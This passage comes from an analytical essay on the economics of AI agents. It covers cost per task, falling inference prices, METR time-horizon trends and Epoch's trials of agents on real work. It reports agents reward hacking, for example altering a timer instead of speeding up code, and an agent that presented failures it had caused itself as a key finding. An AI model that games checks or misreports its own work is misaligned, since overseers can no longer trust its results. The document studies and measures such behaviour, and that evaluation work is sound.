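In February 2026, Stakenborg published a rough model of this kind, concluding that the half-life matters far more than price and that cheaper AI alone can't shift the boundary much. The model assumes a half-life of five hours, a human wage of $150 an hour, and an AI that takes 80 steps per task-hour at 22 cents each, or $17.60 per task-hour. Under these assumptions, people and AI cost the same for tasks of about 16 hours. For a 40-hour task, each success costs around $180,000 with AI, compared with $6,000 for a person.

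Ord pointed Stakenborg to Hamilton's finding that the hazard might fall as tasks get longer. Stakenborg's revision the same month used a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, which gives long tasks a higher chance of success. The limit moved to about 24 hours, and the cost of the 40-hour task fell to around $14,000. The revision also added human review at 20% of the task's length, or $30 per task-hour, and review made up 63% of the total cost.

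The formula can test the claim about prices. The table shows the longest affordable task with Stakenborg's figures, with the price cut about 22-fold to one cent a step, and with the original price but double the half-life.

| | Constant hazard, no review | Weibull, no review | Constant hazard, with review | Weibull, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15 hours | 25 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
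| AI 22 times cheaper | 38 hours | 90 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| Half-life doubled | 31 hours | 50 hours | 17 hours | 21 hours |

Without review, the claim is too strong, because the price cut extends the limit further than doubling the half-life does, by a factor of 2.4 under constant hazard and 3.6 on the Weibull curve. (Stakenborg's first version also overstated the benefit of a longer half-life. It put the limit at 40 to 60 hours after a doubling to ten hours, but the formula gives 31.) However, the longest limits depend on success rates of about one in 190, and nobody has good evidence about how agents perform so far beyond their half-life. These limits also require a free check that works for all those attempts, which is plausible for a formal proof but much less so for a consultant's report.

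With review, the claim is well supported. The same 22-fold cut in the AI's price extends the limit by only three hours under constant hazard and six on the Weibull curve, while doubling the half-life extends it by eight and ten hours. Halving the cost of review to $15 per task-hour would also extend the limit under constant hazard, from 8 hours to 11, almost as much as the cut in the AI's price.

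## How fast does the cost of a given level of performance fall?

The price of AI can mean the list price of one model, the price of a fixed level of performance, or the price of the best performance available. A model's list price per token usually falls slowly. A fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a science exam, has become several times cheaper each year by most estimates, because newer models reach it at lower cost. The best performance available has become more expensive.

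To know when an agent will be cheap enough for a job, a firm needs the price per finished job at a fixed level of performance. If the firm wants to use an agent as soon as any can do the job, it will pay the price of the best agent available.

### What the best agents cost per hour of work

In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether agents were becoming cheaper or more expensive relative to the people they might replace. He measured this by an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the time the task takes a person. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the newest agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable.

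Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's headline results, because METR lets agents run until their performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each agent's horizon grows with the amount spent on a task. At low budgets, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. The returns then shrink until further spending barely increases it.

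If H(C) is the horizon an agent reaches by spending C, its hourly cost is C/H(C). This is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where 1% more spending extends the horizon by 1%. He also marks a saturation point, where it takes 10% more spending to extend the horizon by 1%. Doubling spending from there extends the horizon by only about 7%.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 an hour for people. Beyond the sweet spot, the hourly cost rose steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost of an attempt rose from roughly $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost about $350 an hour, or $525 an attempt, and failed half the time.

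Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects heavier spending. He concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind the horizon trend.

Ord acknowledged that the data were thin. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model. He suspected that the true costs might be several times lower. Some agents also gave no answer until they had nearly used up their budget, which made it hard to tell where their progress stopped. Ord compared hourly cost with horizon, not with release date, so a rise over time is inferred from differences between models.

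The method may also overstate what a typical job costs. If the cost on the chart is a limit on spending per task, the limit has to cover the longest tasks the agent completes, since those successes help raise its horizon. If an agent needs a $20 limit to reach a two-hour horizon but spends only $2 on a typical two-hour job, Ord's calculation would give $10 an hour when the typical job costs $1.

### Epoch's reply

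Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) pointed out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best at its release. The analysis therefore showed what new capabilities cost when they first appeared, but not how much cheaper they became afterwards. Epoch very roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

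Its example came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold even though each token cost more, so the price per token alone would have wrongly suggested that maths was becoming more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch's range.

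Ord had argued elsewhere that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use. In its reply, Epoch agreed that this could make difficult new tasks expensive at first, but doubted that they would stay expensive.

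The two positions are closer than they look, because Ord had said that users would have to wait for costs to come down. They differ over whether the wait will get longer. If a new capability first appears at m times the price a user can afford, and its cost then falls by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is

ln(m)/ln(f)

The wait stays the same as long as m does, and grows only if launch prices keep rising relative to what people would charge for the same work. Suppose the hourly cost of new capabilities at launch doubled every year, and each capability's cost then fell fivefold a year. Each year's new capabilities would take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's (ln 2/ln 5 is 0.43 years), so capabilities that appeared a year apart would become affordable about 17 months apart. Practical use would then advance at about 70% of the speed of the horizon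 trend. If costs fell 13-fold a year instead, the extra wait would be about three months. Under these assumptions, Ord is right that the lag grows, but practical use still advances quickly.

### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the cost of reaching an existing level of performance fell, and how the cost of reaching new levels rose. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest prices available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

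The cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on problems modelled on the AIME maths competition. The fall looked similar on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate is much less certain because it is based on only 19 models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, not just the best value ones, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two.

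Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, the best score achievable at a constant cost per run improved only about half as fast as the record score.

The rate also depended heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The rate varied between maths benchmarks too. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues' cost per success, which fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. Part of that gap probably arises because Erol and colleagues cap the cost of each problem at an expert's fee.

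Epoch AI had earlier estimated much faster falls, between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the score to be matched, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Those figures are for the price per token, so they don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower estimates. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data leave out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

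*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, combines the longer period with the token counts. For each score on five benchmarks, it tracks the cheapest way to reach that score since 2023, using any model and any amount of reasoning. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to roughly 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's own summary gives the same yearly figure.

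In one example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Prices seem to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Across the five benchmarks, they fell by an average of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, which is equivalent to 75-fold and less than 5-fold a year. This slowdown was clear on only three of the benchmarks.

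The researchers' possible explanation, described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up. They didn't test this. The rate of decline also varied by subject, from 39–43% a quarter for chess and other game puzzles to 50–52% for maths.

Emberson and Roodman calculate that, on a logarithmic scale, the price of AI fell about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. They acknowledge that this compares a changing mix of AI services with market prices for more uniform products. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the figures from before 2023 are partly extrapolated from the later trend.

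OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI sells the model and so has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, but its figure is close to the independent estimate.

### A price index for AI

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses economists' standard method for handling products that keep improving. It applies the method to 21,024 list prices for language models and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The November version, which covers January 2025 to July 2026, compares two kinds of price index.

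A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month. If a developer sells one model for $10 per million tokens and then brings out a much better one at the same price, this index records no change. A hedonic index also takes quality into account. Zhu fitted the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a model with constant capability changes over time. Prices per token fell by 7% a year on the matched-model index and by about 40% a year on the hedonic index, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose over the period, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models being on sale.

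The decline came in a few large steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. OpenAI announced its large price cut for Luna on 30 July, probably too late to have much effect on these figures.

The estimate depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that models may have trained on six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. When he dropped those six, the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but the distances between them changed and the estimated yearly fall shrank to between 29% and 32%. With all ten benchmarks, other ways of handling measurement error gave falls as large as 59%.

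Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, because his estimates ranged from large falls to large rises. His counts of each model's tokens per task came from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

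The difference between Zhu's averaging over the whole market and the others' following the cheapest model explains little of the gap between 40% and 13-fold. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year, and among those above the threshold for the top quarter, it fell by 57%. The choice of models matters more. For 56 models whose 2025 use was recorded at one marketplace, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold yearly fall, or a 21-fold fall when the most heavily used models are given more weight.

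### From $50,000 to $500

Epoch's reply to Ord imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 for the job. Its cost has to fall 100-fold to reach $500. If it falls by a factor of f each year, that takes

ln(100)/ln(f)

years.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | Wait for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark score, by the cheapest route | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
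| Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | Benchmark score, on the best-value models | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | Benchmark score, on the best-value models | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability, per token | 40% | 9 years |
| Zhu, matched-model index | The model itself, per token | 7% | About 66 years |

These rates describe different prices. A firm that keeps the same model pays roughly the matched-model price, apart from occasional large cuts. A statistical office measuring price changes across the whole range of AI services needs a hedonic index. The threshold estimates apply to a customer who switches as soon as anything cheaper reaches the same score. Few customers do this, and every switch requires testing the new model's reliability again.

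The threshold estimates are the better guide for the web interface, because the customer is paying for a finished product, however many tokens it takes. The cost of a job is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Zhu's estimate of a nine-year wait (5 to 42 years from the uncertainty in his index alone) holds only if the number of tokens stays the same. In the FrontierMath example, that number fell more than eightfold in eight months.

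Because of the slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found, how fast the cost falls also depends on the capability's age. If the fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter over the first two years, a new capability becomes 100 times cheaper in about 1.4 years. For a two-year-old capability, a further 100-fold fall takes about three years at the 32% rate.

The 22-fold price cut lengthened the longest affordable task from 15 hours to 38 when nobody reviewed the work. Prices would take 1.2 years to fall that far at 13-fold a year, 1.9 years at 5-fold a year and about six years at Zhu's rate.

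All these estimates leave out the cost of checking the work. If testing the interface costs $2,000, the total falls from $52,000 to $2,500, which is 21-fold instead of 100-fold. The estimates also measure the price of an average benchmark score, not the price of succeeding at the same task 99 times out of 100, which may fall more slowly.

### Why costs fall, and what could slow them

Better chips explain a modest part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. To get this figure, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 49% a year accounts for about a quarter of a fivefold yearly fall in cost and less than a sixth of a 13-fold one. Performance per dollar hardly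 changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Most of the rest comes from needing less computation for the same result. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation), train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, or find ways to produce each token with less computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these improvements together cut costs about threefold a year. They based this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition leaves little room for profit on those models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Combining the threefold fall with Epoch's 49% gives a fall of about 4.5-fold a year, before any cut in profit margins.

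AI companies can change their profit margins faster than their technology improves. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, three weeks after introducing it. The mid-range model, Terra, became 20% cheaper. In *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 itself made the system more efficient, lowering serving costs by 20% and improving token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

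Even if those two gains multiply, they lower costs by only about 30%. That is more than Terra's price cut but far less than Luna's. OpenAI may have made other savings or accepted a lower margin. Axios notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on American companies to justify their prices. A company can give up its margin only once, so price cuts that come from lower margins can't continue at the same rate for long.

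Distillation may also have a limit. Epoch thinks there is probably a size below which a model is too small to be a good general agent, however it was trained. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. If so, some of the measured fall is in the price of passing benchmarks, not of doing other tasks equally well. A customer who switched to the cheapest model with the right score could end up with an agent that fails more often on the job.

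A shortage of chips could keep prices up even as the technology improves. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that demand for chips still exceeded supply. It put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing about fourfold a year.

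Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the capacity to run agents, though, because agents also depend on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch's index of capacity for running agents, which includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If software improvements also kept cutting the computation each task needs to a third each year, the number of tasks of a given kind that agents could handle would grow about 14-fold a year. Demand could still grow faster, since developers use the same chips for training and customers keep giving agents longer jobs. Providers would then have little reason to pass on their savings, and the price of a fixed level of performance could fall more slowly than the cost of supplying it.

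## How fast is the length of task AI completes at a fixed reliability growing?

The length of software tasks that leading AI agents complete about half the time now doubles roughly every four months, compared with the seven months METR reported in early 2025. The length of tasks they complete 80% of the time has also grown quickly, but in jumps, and METR's data can't show whether it is growing at exactly the same rate.

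The length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The latest figures date from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. One of these models is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

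METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already complete nearly all the old ones. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If those estimates are too high, the figure of "about a working week" is too high as well.

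### Tasks that need judgement

METR also tested work that a program can't mark right or wrong. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September pre-release testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

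Press accounts differ on how far models fell short at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. Either way, models seem to have improved at this work but not to have become dependable at it.

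Nobody can yet say how fast they are improving, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Reinforcement learning is easier to use in coding and maths, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The 3.6-month figure may therefore describe the kind of work on which AI improves fastest.

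### From seven months to less than four

METR based the seven-month figure on its first set of 170 tasks and on models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, it expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
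|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 197 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The figure of 197 days uses the original estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

Growth looks faster since 2024 on both the old and new sets of tasks, but the acceleration looks stronger on the new set. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The difference between the two trends since 2023 is also less certain than it looks, because the 95% intervals for the doubling time overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

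Claude Opus 4.5's result allows a rough test of these rates. Anthropic released the model in late November 2025, and its 50% horizon was 320 minutes on the expanded set. GPT-6 Astra followed a little over nine months later. In that time, the horizon would have grown to about 14 hours if it doubled every 197 days, 24 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 49 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

A 40-hour working week lies between the last two and implies a doubling about every 97 days. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different tasks and Opus 4.5's horizon could have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. That uncertainty alone allows a doubling time of 74 to 165 days, but even so, a doubling time of seven months now looks too long.

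People who followed the data closely also expected slower growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A horizon of one working week in November would be at the top of her January range, although her forecast was for METR's earlier tasks.

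Developers may have sped up the trend by spending much more on reinforcement learning, which they previously used on a small scale. If so, growth could slow once this training takes up a large share of the computing power they can afford.

The data provide little evidence about whether the growth rate will change. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date). With newer data, Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four growth curves that fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

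### The 16-hour ceiling

A test can measure an agent's 50% horizon only if it includes tasks that the agent often fails. By early 2026, METR's expanded task set had too few such tasks for the best models. It contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but the best models could complete many of them.

The estimates became less precise as a result. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but its 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate, so nobody could tell from this one result whether AI progress had suddenly accelerated or stayed on its earlier trend.

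Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's 20% correction in March 2026 fixed a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR found that the fix affected recent models more than earlier ones. A 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress at the current rate, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any one model's horizon.

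In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the chart could show that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors, but not by how much.

METR doesn't measure every important model. When it added the warning, it hadn't published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap in the chart may therefore reflect METR's limited staff rather than a pause in progress.

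### Does the 80% horizon keep pace?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the alarm over Mythos Preview because a graph based on only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. He noted that performance was much lower on the 80% version, though the graph had the same shape.

If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, the ratio between them should stay constant. These are METR's estimates for six models, in order of release. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the 80% figures for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

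| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

The first five pairs come from the original tasks, and Mythos Preview's comes from the expanded set.

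Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was then almost seven times as long as Opus 4.5's. Before Mythos Preview, a user who needed 80% reliability could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

Jumps like these make the 80% series a poor basis for short-term predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a chart showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against the scenario, and Opus 4.5's 27 minutes later seemed to prove the commenter right. But a few months after that, Mythos Preview reached three hours, so the scenario was too fast by only months.

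Over the whole table, the two horizons grew at similar rates. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025 and Mythos Preview 13 months later. During that time, the 80% horizon grew about 12-fold, doubling roughly every three and a half months, and the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold. The change of tasks could explain part of both increases, since it raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half.

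Opus 4.5's unusually high ratio may come from METR's method, which fits a logistic curve with only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope. If a new model starts to succeed at some very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and so predicts more failures on short tasks. METR acknowledges that better results on hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does just as well on easy ones.

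The two published horizons for each of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are enough to reconstruct each model's whole curve. The curves cross at about 21 minutes, and on shorter tasks the older GPT-5 appears more reliable. Extending the curves gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds for GPT-5 and only 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 might really have been worse at short tasks, but a curve that is too rigid seems the more likely explanation.

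METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, and says that they are not fully independent estimates. The two trends are similar partly for this reason, which weakens the argument that the 99% horizon will follow the same trend as the other two. METR thinks a more flexible curve would be better, and says that the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought.

These six pairs are too noisy to show whether the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is constant at about five or slowly rising. If it is rising, users who need high reliability would benefit less from each new model. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original tasks, so if its 80% horizon really was 27 minutes, its ratio could have been anywhere from 4 to 47. Mythos Preview's ratio could be far above 5.2, because 16 hours is only a lower limit on its 50% horizon.

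The larger the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, the longer users who need 80% reliability have to wait. If the ratio stays at five, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. That is about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, or about eight months if they double every 3.6. With Opus 4.5's ratio of 10.7, the wait at the faster rate would be about a year.

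A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of eight hours if the ratio between the two were five, and of less than four hours at Opus 4.5's ratio. A firm that wants four successes out of five can therefore expect them from such a model only on tasks that take a working day at most, even if the tasks are as clean and self-contained as the ones METR uses.

### What counts as a success when an agent cheats

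Agents sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent asked to make a program faster might alter the timer instead. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for signs of this in the records of runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

In mid-2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

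A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 fail and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the runs with cheating count as failures, 62.5% (50 out of 80) if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Counting cheating as failure always gives the lowest rate, and counting it as success always gives the highest.

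These differences grow when METR turns success rates into horizons. With the logistic slope of 0.6 used earlier, success rates of 50%, 83% and 94% on an 11-hour task correspond to horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours. From the lowest rate to the highest, the success rate less than doubles while the horizon becomes about 25 times as long. Once an agent appears to complete most of the longest tasks, each further failure that a tester removes raises the estimated horizon far beyond the length of any task in the test.

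None of the rules for scoring runs with cheating is right for every purpose. Excluding those runs assumes that the agent would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them all as failures may understate what the agent could have done, since it may cheat on tasks it could have completed properly.

Someone deciding whether to use the agent should normally count cheating as failure. It may be worse than an ordinary failure, because a result that wrongly passes an automatic test is also more likely to get past a quick human check. In the customs example, an agent that made wrong declarations look right would raise the share of mistakes the clerk misses, each of which costs $20,000. A user should therefore start from the 11-hour figure, while a researcher studying what the model might be able to do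 would want all three figures.

The rule for scoring cheating can also change the measured trend. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success would make horizons appear to grow faster than useful ability, while counting it as failure could hide some real improvement.

### Growth rates are more certain than horizons

Estimates of the doubling time usually change less than estimates of individual models' horizons when the tasks or the analysis are revised. When METR expanded its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, though individual models' horizons fell by as much as 57% or rose by as much as 55%. A reanalysis from November 2026 changed doubling times by less than 10% and horizons by much more.

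The software that runs the tests can affect the measured horizon. METR reported in January that it had run five models on the original tasks with both its old software and a new system. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes with the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this was probably chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

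An error that makes every horizon twice as long shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by one doubling time, or about 3.6 months at the current rate, but doesn't change the doubling time itself. A tenfold error shifts the date by a year, compared with almost two years when horizons doubled every seven months. Forecasts of dates are therefore less sensitive to errors in the horizons when growth is faster.

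Errors in METR's human times affect the doubling time if they grow with task length. Suppose the times are accurate for one-hour tasks, but tasks listed at 40 hours actually take 20. A measured rise from 1 to 40 hours (5.3 doublings) would then be a rise from 1 to 20 hours (4.3 doublings), and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.4 months. This kind of error is plausible because METR estimated the human times for most of its longest tasks instead of measuring them.

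The growth rate measured on software tasks may apply to other kinds of work better than the horizon does. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. If computer work that depends on vision still has horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software, and both double every 3.6 months, the vision work is about 19 to 24 months behind software. That estimate is for test tasks, and Naam argues that on research work inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

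## Do thresholds measured on benchmarks hold in real work?

Thresholds measured on benchmarks usually don't hold in real work. When an employer or a paying client decides whether a result is good enough, AI agents succeed much less often than benchmark scores suggest. In October 2026, the best agents met about two thirds of the requirements for Epoch AI's own work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. On freelance projects, the best agent of mid-2026 satisfied about one client in six, up from one in forty in October 2025.

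### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes trying to get the best agents of February 2026 to do his work. He gave them three tasks that people had done at the institute, mostly his own. The agents failed all three, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would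 set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Some of their mistakes would be easy to miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much in its chart.

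Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had removed one basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as AI does more of the work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test of six models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

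### Partial credit and usable work

A firm could use most of an agent's results if the agent did 65% of tasks perfectly and failed the rest. If the agent instead did about two thirds of what each task requires, every result would need further work before the firm could use it.

A task with many requirements is hard to complete even for an agent that meets most of them. If an agent meets each of 20 requirements 90% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. If it meets each one 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the share of attempts that produce usable work can still stay far below the average partial-credit score for a long time and then catch up quickly.

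An incomplete result may be worth having if it is cheap to repair. If r is the cost of repairing it, the draft saves money when

c + k + r < h

Suppose an employee needs eight hours to write a report, and checking the agent's draft takes one. If the missing 35% of the requirements account for 35% of the work, the repair takes 2.8 hours and the draft saves 4.2 hours. If the missing requirements are the difficult ones and take 7.5 hours, checking and repair take 8.5 hours in total, longer than writing the report from scratch. Hong and colleagues suspect that agents earned their scores on the easier requirements. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

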